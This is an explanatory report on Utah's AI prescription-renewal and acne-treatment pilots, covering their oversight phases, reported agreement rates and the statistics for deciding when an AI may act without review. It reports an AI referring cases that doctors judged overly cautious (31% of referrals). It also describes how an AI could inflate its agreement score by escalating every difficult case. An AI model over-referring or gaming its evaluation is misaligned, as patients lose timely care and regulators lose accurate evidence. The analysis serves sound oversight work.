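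Rodrigues and colleagues found seven randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin dosing up to July 2026. None showed an increase in severe hypoglycaemia, but they were mostly small and short. The trials also tested very different products, from advice for doctors to automatic pumps, so a good result for one is weak evidence about the others.

Developers can put fixed limits on a learned model by having a simpler program allow or block each dose it proposes. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with simulated diabetes patients. Its program enforces at least an hour between mealtime-type doses and can block actions based on the glucose reading. In the earlier example, a one-hour wait would have prevented the second and third units. But the same wait could delay insulin that a patient needs after a second helping, and a limit on large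 doses will not correct a model that keeps giving too little. Testers therefore need to count how often the limits block the model's doses and record what happens to the patient each time, because a model can have a good time in range while depending on the limits every day to stay safe.

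## Utah's limited rollout of AI prescribing

Utah lets a few companies offer AI prescribing to the public in a limited rollout, whereas the trials described so far recruited volunteers for a study. The rollout is restricted by drug, patient group and time, and the companies report regularly to the state. The first company, Doctronic, started renewing prescriptions in January 2026. Utah has since authorised AI that renews psychiatric drugs and AI that examines patients with acne and writes their first prescription. When the state published Doctronic's first results, doctors were still checking every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so those results don't show how patients fare when the AI acts alone.

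### How Utah suspends its rules

Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to authorise a prescription. In 2024 the state legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign agreements that relax particular state rules for one company, one product and a limited time. The agency that regulates the activity must also sign, which for prescribing is the Division of Professional Licensing.

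The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the version that all parties signed in October 2025, despite its title. It runs for 12 months. The division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company follows the agreed procedures and uses its AI only to renew prescriptions. It also promises not to discipline the doctor named on a renewal merely for relying on the AI, if that doctor has no direct contact with the patient. Federal law and privacy law still apply, and patients can still sue. Each month, Doctronic must report how many requests its AI accepted and refused and how often doctors agreed. It must also tell the office about any complaint or harm it learns of. The office can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

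According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription in these pilots is issued under a human doctor's licence, and each company must either carry malpractice insurance that covers its AI or self-insure. The office also says that the licensing standards for these doctors have not changed, which is hard to reconcile with the promise not to discipline them. A patient could still sue, but Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind an AI is responsible for its mistakes as a prescribing doctor would be.

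Doctronic's terms of service made claims even harder to bring, stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capping damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. The office now says that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

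Utah can suspend only its own rules. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law technically doesn't let AI handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The pilots therefore depend partly on the FDA not intervening, and it could reconsider.

### One renewal request from start to finish

Suppose a man takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, and has no refills left. When he asks Doctronic for a renewal, the company must tell him that he is dealing with AI, how it will use his data and how to complain to the state. He creates an account, proves his identity through an outside verification service and photographs his pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug and dose from the photograph and checks that the name matches his. If it can't do both, it stops processing his request and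 he gets an email address for technical support.

Next, Doctronic looks up his prescriptions through Surescripts, which supplies pharmacy dispensing records. If the records show a more recent prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah. The drug must also be on an agreed list of about 190 medicines for conditions ranging from asthma to depression. The list excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics, and controlled substances such as opioids.

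The AI then interviews him. It asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether he has new symptoms, side effects, allergies, illnesses or other medicines. It also asks whether he has had the blood tests that patients on the drug should have. It compares his answers with clinical guidelines and can then only renew the existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, not change the dose or start a new drug. The AI must escalate the case to a doctor if his answers conflict, suggest a complication or fall outside the guidelines, and he can ask for a doctor at any point.

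If the AI approves a renewal, the prescription goes to the pharmacy the patient chose, though in the first phase of the pilot a doctor must approve it beforehand. The pharmacist can see that an AI generated the renewal and can refer the renewal to a Doctronic doctor. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video before getting another.

### Missing medical records

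This process works badly when the patient doesn't know something important. Dispensing records show which drugs he collected, but not his blood pressure or blood test results. If his kidneys have deteriorated without his knowing, he can answer every question honestly and still get a dose that no longer suits him. A doctor who reviews only what the AI gathered could make the same mistake.

In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record or arrange a video appointment. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free appointment, and note the reasons of those who declined. The office worried that a requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate, who may have the most to gain.

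The office also argued that doctors and pharmacists are often no better informed in ordinary practice. Utah pharmacists can give emergency refills based on dispensing records, telehealth doctors often lack earlier records, and doctors covering for colleagues may work through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. These comparisons are fair but incomplete, as the office concedes. An emergency doctor without records can at least examine the patient, and past test results matter most in long-term illness.

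To limit the danger, the office relied on the drug list, which it said leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes the diabetes drug metformin, which the same memorandum gives as an example of a drug for which kidney tests are relevant. The office also proposed requiring a blood test around the time of the first refill for chlorthalidone, another drug on the list.

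The memorandum proposes extra checks for other risky drugs. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which reduce blood clotting, the AI would ask about bleeding, possible signs of a brain haemorrhage, recent use of aspirin or similar painkillers, and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" would stop the AI from renewing the drug and send the case to a doctor. Patients would also need current laboratory results and a doctor's visit after about 90 days.

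The office has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative used in some headache medicines. Outside clinicians had reviewed the list before launch and had some drugs taken off it, but that review was not enough. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards later raised the concerns about flecainide and the clotting drugs.

### Doctronic's three review phases

Part 3C of Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the signed agreement, divides the pilot into three phases. In Phase 1, doctors review every renewal decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. In Phase 2, the AI sends prescriptions directly for the next 1,000 patients, and doctors review every decision afterwards. In Phase 3, doctors review 5 to 10% of renewals each month and analyse escalated cases every quarter.

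Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the law behind the programme, described its principle as "doctor, not device" in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. That describes Phase 1 well, but by Phase 3 no doctor would look at most of the renewals the AI approves.

During Phase 1, Doctronic measures how often the AI approves requests, how often doctors agree with it and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy. Later phases also measure how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, how satisfied patients are and how long a renewal takes. However, Part 3C sets no thresholds for these measures that the AI must meet before it can advance. The office has to approve the move to Phase 2, so it may decide how much agreement is enough only after seeing the results.

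Since launch, the office has tightened the rule for advancing beyond Phase 1, which originally covered 250 patients in total, whatever drugs they took. Each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. Under the old rule, the AI could have qualified mainly on blood-pressure pills and then started renewing anticlotting drugs it had rarely handled. The drug list has at least nine classes, so if the new groups match them, doctors will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the AI can renew every drug on the list on its own.

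Before launch, Doctronic supported its application with its own study of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and preferred the AI's work in 36.1%. The company reported finding no clinical information that the AI had invented.

These figures impressed Utah's Department of Commerce, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). However, they are weak evidence for this pilot. Doctronic's co-founders co-wrote the study. Treatment plans matched in most of the cases where the diagnoses did not, perhaps because many minor illnesses need the same care. Matching plans may therefore be a fairly easy test. Most importantly, the AI in the study was diagnosing new problems in urgent-care patients, whereas renewing a prescription requires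 checking whether an existing treatment is still right.

### Legion Health's psychiatric renewals

Utah's agreement with Legion Health covers a narrower task and sets numerical thresholds. Legion's AI renews maintenance drugs for mental illness, such as SSRIs for depression or anxiety. It is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose, or renew antipsychotics or controlled substances, including benzodiazepines. Most Utah counties have a shortage of mental-health providers, according to a briefing by the Utah Department of Commerce.

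The AI must hand the case to a clinician at once if it finds suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for human review. These rules protect patients only if the AI detects the problem. Someone in the early stages of mania may feel unusually well and report nothing wrong, and an antidepressant can make mania worse.

A doctor reviews each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes out, and the rate of agreement with the AI must be above 98%, which allows at most four disagreements. Doctors review the next 1,000 requests after the prescriptions go out, and the rate must be above 99%, which allows at most nine disagreements. After that, doctors review random samples every month.

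Setting a number in advance makes it harder to excuse a poor result later. The briefing doesn't specify whether agreement covers all requests or only those the AI would renew. If only renewals count, Legion could raise its score by escalating every difficult case. That would be safe, but the result would provide little evidence of whether the AI can handle those cases.

### Doctronic's first five months

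In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* both report the results without giving the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The last column below applies the reported percentages to 1,000 hypothetical requests to show how they relate.

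| Result | Reported share | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | 72% of requests | 720 |
| First doctor agreed | 91% of recommended renewals | 655 |
| First or second doctor agreed | 97% of recommended renewals | 698 |
| Neither doctor agreed | 3% of recommended renewals | 22 |
| **AI referred the request to a doctor** | 28% of requests | 280 |
| Doctor found the referral appropriate | 69% of referrals | 193 |
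| Doctor found it overly cautious | 31% of referrals | 87 |

When the first doctor did not agree to a renewal, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor then reviewed the case and usually decided that the AI had gathered enough. Reviewing only the disagreements could raise the agreement rate but not lower it, just as having radiologists re-read the disputed X-rays could only lower ChestLink's error rate in Finland. A fairer check would also send some approved renewals to a second doctor, who might question a few of them.

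For that reason, 91% is the better estimate of how often a doctor accepts the AI's decision to renew. Neither figure would pass Legion's first test, which allows no more than four disagreements in 250 requests. At 91% agreement, there would be about 22. The comparison is rough, because the drugs differ and the state may count agreement differently, but it shows that including a numerical limit in a company's agreement with the state can make a large difference.

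Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Mello had criticised the lack of a plan for an independent evaluation after deployment. The state has since begun one, according to *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, but the slides give no findings.

The same slides report that doctors agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. This comparison is useful because even a perfect AI could not agree with every doctor if the doctors disagree among themselves. But equal agreement rates can come from very different mistakes. For example, two doctors might differ over whether to wait for a routine test, while the AI might occasionally renew a drug that is harming the patient.

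About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that none of the disagreements was rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". Doctronic supplied the analyses, using a published rating method. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office concluded that the system's safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely.

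The lack of reported incidents is welcome, but it is limited evidence of safety. Doctors were approving every prescription, and some harms from an unsuitable drug develop slowly. For example, a patient whose kidney function declines over six months may never connect the decline with a renewed prescription.

When the AI is too cautious, some patients also have to wait for a doctor they didn't need. The office says it welcomes overcaution in a new system and is not rushing to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. Unless tuning also makes the AI better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, it will let more unsuitable renewals through. Doctors would need to review the AI again after tuning, since their earlier agreement applied to a more cautious version.

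The argument for the pilot is that it would help patients who would otherwise go without their medicine. The office cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because patients don't take drugs as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. In its early update, the office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, only anecdotes about features such as round-the-clock service and support for several languages. Showing that the AI prevents missed doses would require comparing its users with similar patients who renew in the usual way, and the benchmarks in Part 3C do not include such a comparison.

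### The medical board's demand for suspension

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board complained that it learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that a refill is a medical decision because someone has to check for side effects, new drug interactions and doses that need changing. Without that check, patients could stay on outdated or poorly chosen treatment for months or years.

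The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was already operating at the normal standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had examined the pilot before launch, and that the office could change or cancel it if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also noted that the board's role is advisory and objected that 11 of its 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting.

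The state's main answer holds only for Phase 1. In Phase 2, patients could collect the AI's renewals before a doctor had reviewed them, which the board opposes. The American College of Physicians acknowledged that doctors were reviewing renewals in the current phase, but said it was concerned about any proposal to let AI approve them independently. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) rejected the idea that renewals are low-risk administrative work.

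Much of the dispute depends on how carefully doctors now reassess patients when renewing prescriptions. An AI that asks every patient about side effects and new medicines could be an improvement if doctors only glance at most renewals, but the pilot removes a safeguard if they regularly use renewals to catch worsening illness. In its letter, the board asserts that reassessment is necessary but gives no evidence of how often it happens, and the office admits in its memorandum that good national data are scarce. Testers could settle part of the question by giving the same requests, some with hidden problems, to the AI and to doctors working at their usual pace.

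Mello thinks the pilot deserves serious analysis because many patients struggle to see a doctor, but she warns that they may lose a chance to get preventive care. She also worries about "scope creep," in which a company substantially changes an accepted system without facing the same scrutiny again.

The board did not get the suspension it had asked for, but it now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on proposals before approval. In its slides, the state asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. Mello has joined the state's advisory group on health-care AI.

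### From renewing prescriptions to diagnosing acne

A renewal starts from a doctor's earlier diagnosis and choice of drug. In the acne pilot that Utah approved in October 2026, Nolla Health's AI makes both decisions itself. Adults submit photographs of their face and answer structured questions in an app, which starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce. The AI then selects from treatment plans that the company has approved in advance. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI can't create a new plan, prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

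These limits make a dangerous prescription unlikely, but the AI could still misdiagnose someone. Rosacea, for example, can resemble acne, and some acne creams irritate it. Nolla says licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's treatment recommendations in real cases. Since most people who download an acne app probably have acne, an AI could reach a figure like that while regularly failing to recognise other conditions. A better test would include many patients whose rash looks like acne but isn't.

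A doctor approves the AI's prescriptions for the first 100 patients before it issues them. After that, the AI prescribes by itself. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, a doctor reviews its work daily during the second stage, which covers 500 patients, and checks a weekly sample in the third. If the AI keeps making the same mistake, more patients could receive the wrong cream before a doctor notices under weekly review than under daily review.

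Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether it needed FDA permission before the pilot started. The office says its agreements do not affect the FDA's authority, so they do not settle her question.

### Where each pilot stands

Two more companies have joined the programme. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic-floor exercise and care plans for women. Neither had started by October 8, 2026.

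| Company | AI's task | Review before the decision takes effect | Review afterwards | Agreement required | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 drugs | 250 prescriptions per drug group | 1,000 patients, then 5–10% monthly | No figure in Part 3C | Phase 1 |
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric drugs | 250 requests | 1,000 requests, then monthly samples | Above 98%, then above 99% | Authorised; no results reported |
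| Nolla Health | Diagnose and treat acne | 100 patients | 500 patients, then weekly samples | Not reported | Started in autumn 2026 |
| August AI | Renew routine prescriptions | Every renewal in the first phase | Not reported | Not reported | Not started by October 8 |
| Expect Fitness | Plan pelvic-floor therapy | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not started by October 8 |

*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on. Such systems could help fill the gaps in Doctronic's evidence because they hold patients' test results and can see who later needs hospital treatment.

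Doctronic's first 12 months were due to end in October 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says any extension requires a new decision, and its FAQ does not record one. The FAQ also still describes the move to Phase 2 as needing the office's approval. If the office extends the pilot, it could set a minimum agreement rate and publish the number of cases before letting the AI send renewals straight to pharmacies.

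## How much evidence justifies the next stage

A minimum agreement rate works as a statistical test. The AI passes or fails on a sample of cases, so chance can affect the result. The sample size determines how often a bad system will pass, how often a good one will fail, and how rare a harm the test can rule out.

### Legion's thresholds as a test

Legion Health's first test requires agreement above 98%, or at most four disagreements in 250 renewal requests. But a regulator cares about the true rate, meaning how often doctors would disagree over many thousands of future requests. If every request has the same chance *d* of a disagreement, the binomial formula gives the chance of passing:

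chance of passing = sum, for k = 0 to 4, of C(250, k) × dᵏ × (1 − d)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 250 requests end in disagreement. The same formula works for Legion's second test, which allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000 requests.

| True agreement rate | Chance of passing the first test | Chance of passing the second test |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 2.7% | Below 0.1% |
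| 97% | 12.8% | Below 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 89.2% | 45.7% |
| 99.5% | 99.1% | 96.9% |

An AI with a true agreement rate of 97% is below the threshold but would pass the first test about 13% of the time. One with a true agreement rate of 99% would fail about 11% of the time. Four disagreements in 250 give an observed disagreement rate of 1.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 4.0%.

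The 97% system would almost certainly fail the second test, but its prescriptions would already be going to pharmacies during that test. Over 1,000 requests, doctors reviewing its decisions afterward would disagree with about 30. Legion could limit the damage by ending the test at the tenth disagreement, when failure is certain. This system would reach that point after about 333 requests on average.

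A stricter first test would protect more patients. The state could allow at most one disagreement in 250 requests, which would give a 98% system no more than a 5% chance of passing, but a 99% system would then fail 71% of the time. Reviewing 1,000 requests before issue and allowing up to 12 disagreements would distinguish the two systems much better. The 98% system would pass about 4% of the time and the 99% system about 79%, but doctors would have to review four times as many requests at this stage.

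### The rule of three

An AI can agree with doctors 99% of the time and still occasionally make a disastrous error. Testers have to count these errors directly to find out how often they happen, and they usually see none.

If a harm has a true rate of *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the harm's rate after *n* cases without one. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three", for samples larger than 30, to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications.

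| Cases without a harm | 95% upper bound on its rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 | 1 in 417 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Legion's first two stages include 1,250 requests in total. Even if none of them led to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 400. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without serious harm, or about 47,000 if one serious harm occurs.

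Doctronic's record is smaller still. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites data that Utah's public radio station KUER published in October. Doctronic received 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and its AI completed fewer than 600. The company reports no adverse events. Six hundred cases without an adverse event would put the upper bound on the adverse event rate at 1 in 200, and that bound would apply to the AI together with the doctors who approved its renewals.

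The rule also assumes that someone would notice every harm. If only half are noticed, the true bound is twice as high. The rule further assumes that cases are independent, but Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost at once to renew a second or third prescription. If a patient has undetected kidney disease, all three renewals could be wrong for the same reason. The number of patients is therefore a safer value for *n* than the number of prescriptions.

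The most common mistake is to count cases in which the harm could not have happened. For pilots that start new treatment, such as Nolla Health's acne service, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases". But if only ten of 300 patients have a condition that should trigger a hard stop, such as pregnancy, an AI that catches all ten could still have a true miss rate of 26%. Testers can solve this by adding simulated patients who have these conditions.

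Some statisticians think the rule of three discards useful information. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends a Bayesian method, in which researchers express what they already know as a range of likely rates and then update it with the new cases. If the earlier evidence is equivalent to about 1,000 clean cases, 1,250 new ones give an upper bound of about 1 in 750, compared with 1 in 417 without the earlier evidence. Using earlier evidence is reasonable when it comes from a similar task, but a company would have an incentive to exaggerate the similarity. A regulator should therefore choose the starting assumptions, or at least check whether sceptical ones lead to the same decision.

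*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several of these upper bounds exaggerates the risk, because the harms are unlikely to all occur at their highest plausible rates. Similarly, if a regulator compares the AI's upper bound with doctors' average error rate, the AI will look worse even when the two are equally safe.

### Why agreement is not correctness

All of these calculations treat the reviewer's decision as the truth, but reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose an AI correctly decides whether to renew in 98% of cases and the reviewing doctor does so in 95%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree in 93.2% of cases:

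0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.932

The AI would fail Legion's test even though it is better than the doctor. An AI can pass the test's 98% agreement threshold only if reviewers are extremely consistent or tend to go along with its answer. In Utah's early Doctronic data, the first reviewer accepted 91% of the AI's renewals, and doctors seem to agree with each other only about as often as they agree with the AI. Another doctor in the AI's place might therefore also have failed the test.

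Regulators need to know how often doctors disagree with each other on the same cases. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now expects companies to publish the AI's disagreement rate next to a measured rate for pairs of human reviewers. Companies should also publish the results that triggered each move to a new phase.

Agreement between the AI and the doctor can also overstate accuracy, because if both lack the same information, they can make the same mistake and it will count as a success. Levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone on Doctronic's list, needs blood tests for safe use. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found no public evidence that Doctronic's system has access to laboratory results, and wrote that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system doesn't have.

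Doctors who work for the company, or who see the AI's answer first, may also be too ready to agree.

The same pilot can produce very different figures. Doctronic's doctors agreed with its AI on about 85% of renewals and referrals combined, while the company publicises a 97% figure that includes second opinions on renewals. In the KUER data, both reviewers disagreed with the AI on safety grounds in 13 renewals. If those came from the roughly 600 requests that the AI completed, the rate is a little over 2%. This may be the most useful figure, because it leaves out disputes over paperwork and routine tests. Doctronic's agreement with the state at least requires the company to report separately how often doctors agree with the AI's acceptances and with its denials.

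### Better ways to score decisions

The simplest improvement is to have two clinicians who don't work for the company decide each case from the patient's full record, without seeing the AI's answer or each other's. A third can settle disagreements. The clinicians' decisions serve as the reference standard, and their disagreements provide the human baseline at no extra cost. Utah has moved partway towards this. In pilots like Nolla's, two independent doctors must approve each early prescription, but they review the AI's choice rather than make their own. Nonalgorithmic reports that ten volunteer clinicians are also checking Doctronic's figures.

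Errors should also be weighted by severity. Utah already has each disagreement over a Doctronic renewal scored for risk. Suppose two psychiatric AIs each disagree with doctors on four of 250 requests, so both have 98.4% agreement. In all four of the first AI's disagreements, the doctor wanted a routine test. Three of the second AI's are the same, but in the fourth it renewed an antidepressant for a patient with signs of mania. If a possible minor harm counts 5 points and a possible life-threatening one counts 100, the first AI scores 20 and the second 115.

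Under these weights, an AI could offset one life-threatening error by avoiding 20 minor ones. A separate limit on severe errors prevents that. Patients should be among the people who set the weights, and the group should set them before seeing any results.

Needless escalation should count as an error too, but a limit on it would reward companies for escalating less. The Utah office says its agreements are written to avoid that incentive. Any limit should therefore be loose, and a good result on it should never make up for missed danger.

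Escalation also has to lead to timely help. Under Legion's agreement, urgent cases are supposed to reach a provider's queue within 24 business hours, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026). If a business day is eight hours, a suicidal patient whom the AI correctly identifies could wait three business days to reach the queue, and the case would still count as a success in an agreement rate.

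The best evidence is patient outcomes. Mesko (2026), in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, calls for prospective studies that measure prescribing errors, drug interactions, adverse events and outcomes in different patient groups. Such studies need many participants. Suppose 1% of patients normally go to hospital within a month of a renewal, and a regulator wants to rule out a rise to 1.5%. A standard non-inferiority trial would need about 6,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out that rise if the AI is as safe as normal care. Reviewing the AI's decisions is quicker, so it makes sense to use such reviews to justify the early moves from one stage to the next, and to require outcome data before most patients lose a doctor's review.

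### Looking at the results more than once

Legion's first test is hard to pass by luck if the results are judged only after all 250 cases, but much easier if the company can choose when to stop.

Suppose an AI has a true agreement rate of 97%, and the regulator checks it after 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250 cases, promoting it the first time its observed agreement is above 98%. At the first check, the AI is promoted only if it has no disagreements, which happens 22% of the time. If it fails, it has four more chances. Its overall chance of promotion is 36%, compared with 13% if the regulator checks only once, after 250 cases.

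Allowing retries has the same effect. If the company can repeat the whole test on 250 new cases whenever it fails, this AI has about a 50% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The Utah office says a company that misses a benchmark does not advance, which is a good start, but the number of retries matters as much as the threshold.

One remedy is to make each check stricter. With five checks and a total error allowance of 5%, the regulator can allow 1% for each check. This correction is somewhat stricter than necessary, because the checks share most of their data. Drug trials often use group-sequential designs, which account for this overlap and usually require very strong evidence to declare success early.

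A different approach, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, updates a score for the evidence after every case. Suppose the regulator would accept a disagreement rate of 1% and wants to reject a rate of 3%. The score starts at 1. An agreement is slightly more likely if the AI's rate is 1%, so it multiplies the score by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02. A disagreement is three times as likely if the rate is 3%, so it divides the score by three. The regulator moves the AI to the next stage if the score reaches 20.

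An AI with a 3% disagreement rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching the threshold of 20, however often anyone checks the results. A good AI can move to the next stage after 147 agreements in a row, and each disagreement adds about 54 cases to the number required. With four disagreements, it would need about 367 cases, whereas Legion's rule allows four disagreements in 250 cases.

These corrections apply to decisions to move a system to the next stage early. A regulator can stop a system for safety at any time without raising the chance that a bad one passes, although frequent checks will sometimes stop a good system because of poor results that occurred by chance.

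### Whether evidence carries over

Evidence about one use is often weak evidence about another. Legion's list has 13 drugs, including sertraline, bupropion and venlafaxine. Bupropion can trigger seizures and venlafaxine can raise blood pressure, so the AI has to ask different questions about each. If 2% of requests are for bupropion, the first 250 will include about five, and deciding all five correctly would still be compatible with an error rate of 45% on bupropion requests.

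Utah recognised this problem when it changed Doctronic's rule to require 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines. *ClinGuard (2026)*, a proposed system for governing clinical AI, goes further and grants autonomy separately for each combination of task, version of the clinical pathway and hospital unit. An AI might then be allowed to renew blood-pressure prescriptions without approval in one clinic but not in another.

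This is the safest approach, but it quickly becomes impractical. Nine drug groups, four clinics and three patient groups make 108 combinations. At 250 cases each, doctors would have to review 27,000 cases, and some combinations might take years to reach 250.

A regulator can reduce the testing burden by asking which part of the system each case tests. Doctronic's AI reads a pill bottle the same way whether it holds a statin or a clotting drug, so evidence that it reads labels correctly should carry over between drugs. Questions about bleeding apply only to some drugs, so even thousands of statin renewals don't test how well the AI asks them. At a new clinic, the medical rules stay the same but the records may be incomplete or arrive late, so testers should concentrate on the data.

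Statisticians can also share evidence between groups through partial pooling, which moves each group's estimated error rate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the group has few cases. This makes the estimates for small groups less sensitive to chance, but it can hide a dangerous exception. If eight drug groups have low error rates and the ninth has only a handful of cases, the ninth will look safe mostly because of the other eight. Partial pooling is therefore better suited to minor errors than to severe ones.

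A new version of the AI raises the same question of how much evidence is enough. Developers can run it on the old cases and have clinicians review every decision that changed. This works well for label reading but less well for interviews, because the new version may ask different questions and the original patients are no longer there to answer them.

### Published rules for graduated autonomy

Most proposals require evidence before an AI gains more authority but set no numerical thresholds. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI (2026)* starts with an AI that only monitors patients and raises alerts, then extends its authority as evidence of safe and stable behaviour accumulates. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* asks applicants to propose benchmarks for moving between phases and a plan for moving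 back, both of which the office and the licensing agency must approve. Having applicants propose the benchmarks lets each rule fit the product, but it also explains why Legion has numerical thresholds and Doctronic's original agreement has none.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, offer a more exact rule for AI agents in professional work generally. They divide an agent's outputs into separate blocks and measure how often a human has to correct it. The agent gains autonomy in one skill if three conditions hold:

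- its correction rate is lower than it was three blocks earlier;
- the rate is also below a fixed limit;
- a person authorises the change.

If an automatic quality score is available, enough outputs must also pass it. The agent automatically loses autonomy if its correction rate rises too far.

The asymmetry makes sense because a wrong promotion usually does more harm than a wrong demotion. Weber and Taneja also recognise that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped paying attention, and recommend planting test cases to find out. But because the rule requires improvement, an agent that needed no corrections three blocks ago could never be promoted, since it can't improve on zero. The rule also gives the agent a new chance with every block and does not correct for the repeated attempts. Their pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and an AI judge, and it measured output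 quality, not whether the promotion rule makes good decisions.

### A worked promotion rule

Suppose an AI renews prescriptions for two blood-pressure drugs, lisinopril and amlodipine, for adults at one group of clinics. A doctor approves every renewal in advance. The company wants the AI to send renewals straight to pharmacies, with a doctor reviewing each one within a working day.

Before testing begins, the company locks the software and the regulator appoints two outside clinicians. Both clinicians decide each of 1,000 consecutive renewal requests using the patient's full record, without seeing the AI's answer, and a third settles disagreements. A wrong renewal is a serious error if it could put the patient in hospital, and a minor error otherwise. The company may make two attempts, so each test allows a 2.5% chance of a wrong pass per attempt, or 5% in total. At 2.5%, if no events occur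 in n cases, the upper bound on the event rate is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n.

| Measure | Needed to pass | What the limit rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | None in 1,000 requests | A true rate above about 1 in 270 |
| Minor errors | At most 11 in 1,000 requests | A true rate of 2% or more |
| Missed hard stops | None in 370 simulated patients | A true miss rate above 1% |
| Needless escalation | At most 20% of safe requests | An AI that passes by referring nearly everyone |

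A serious error, a missed hard stop or a twelfth minor error ends the attempt at once. The company can then fix the software and try again with new requests and new simulated patients. If each clinician spends five minutes on a request, the two of them need about 167 hours per attempt, plus time to settle disagreements.

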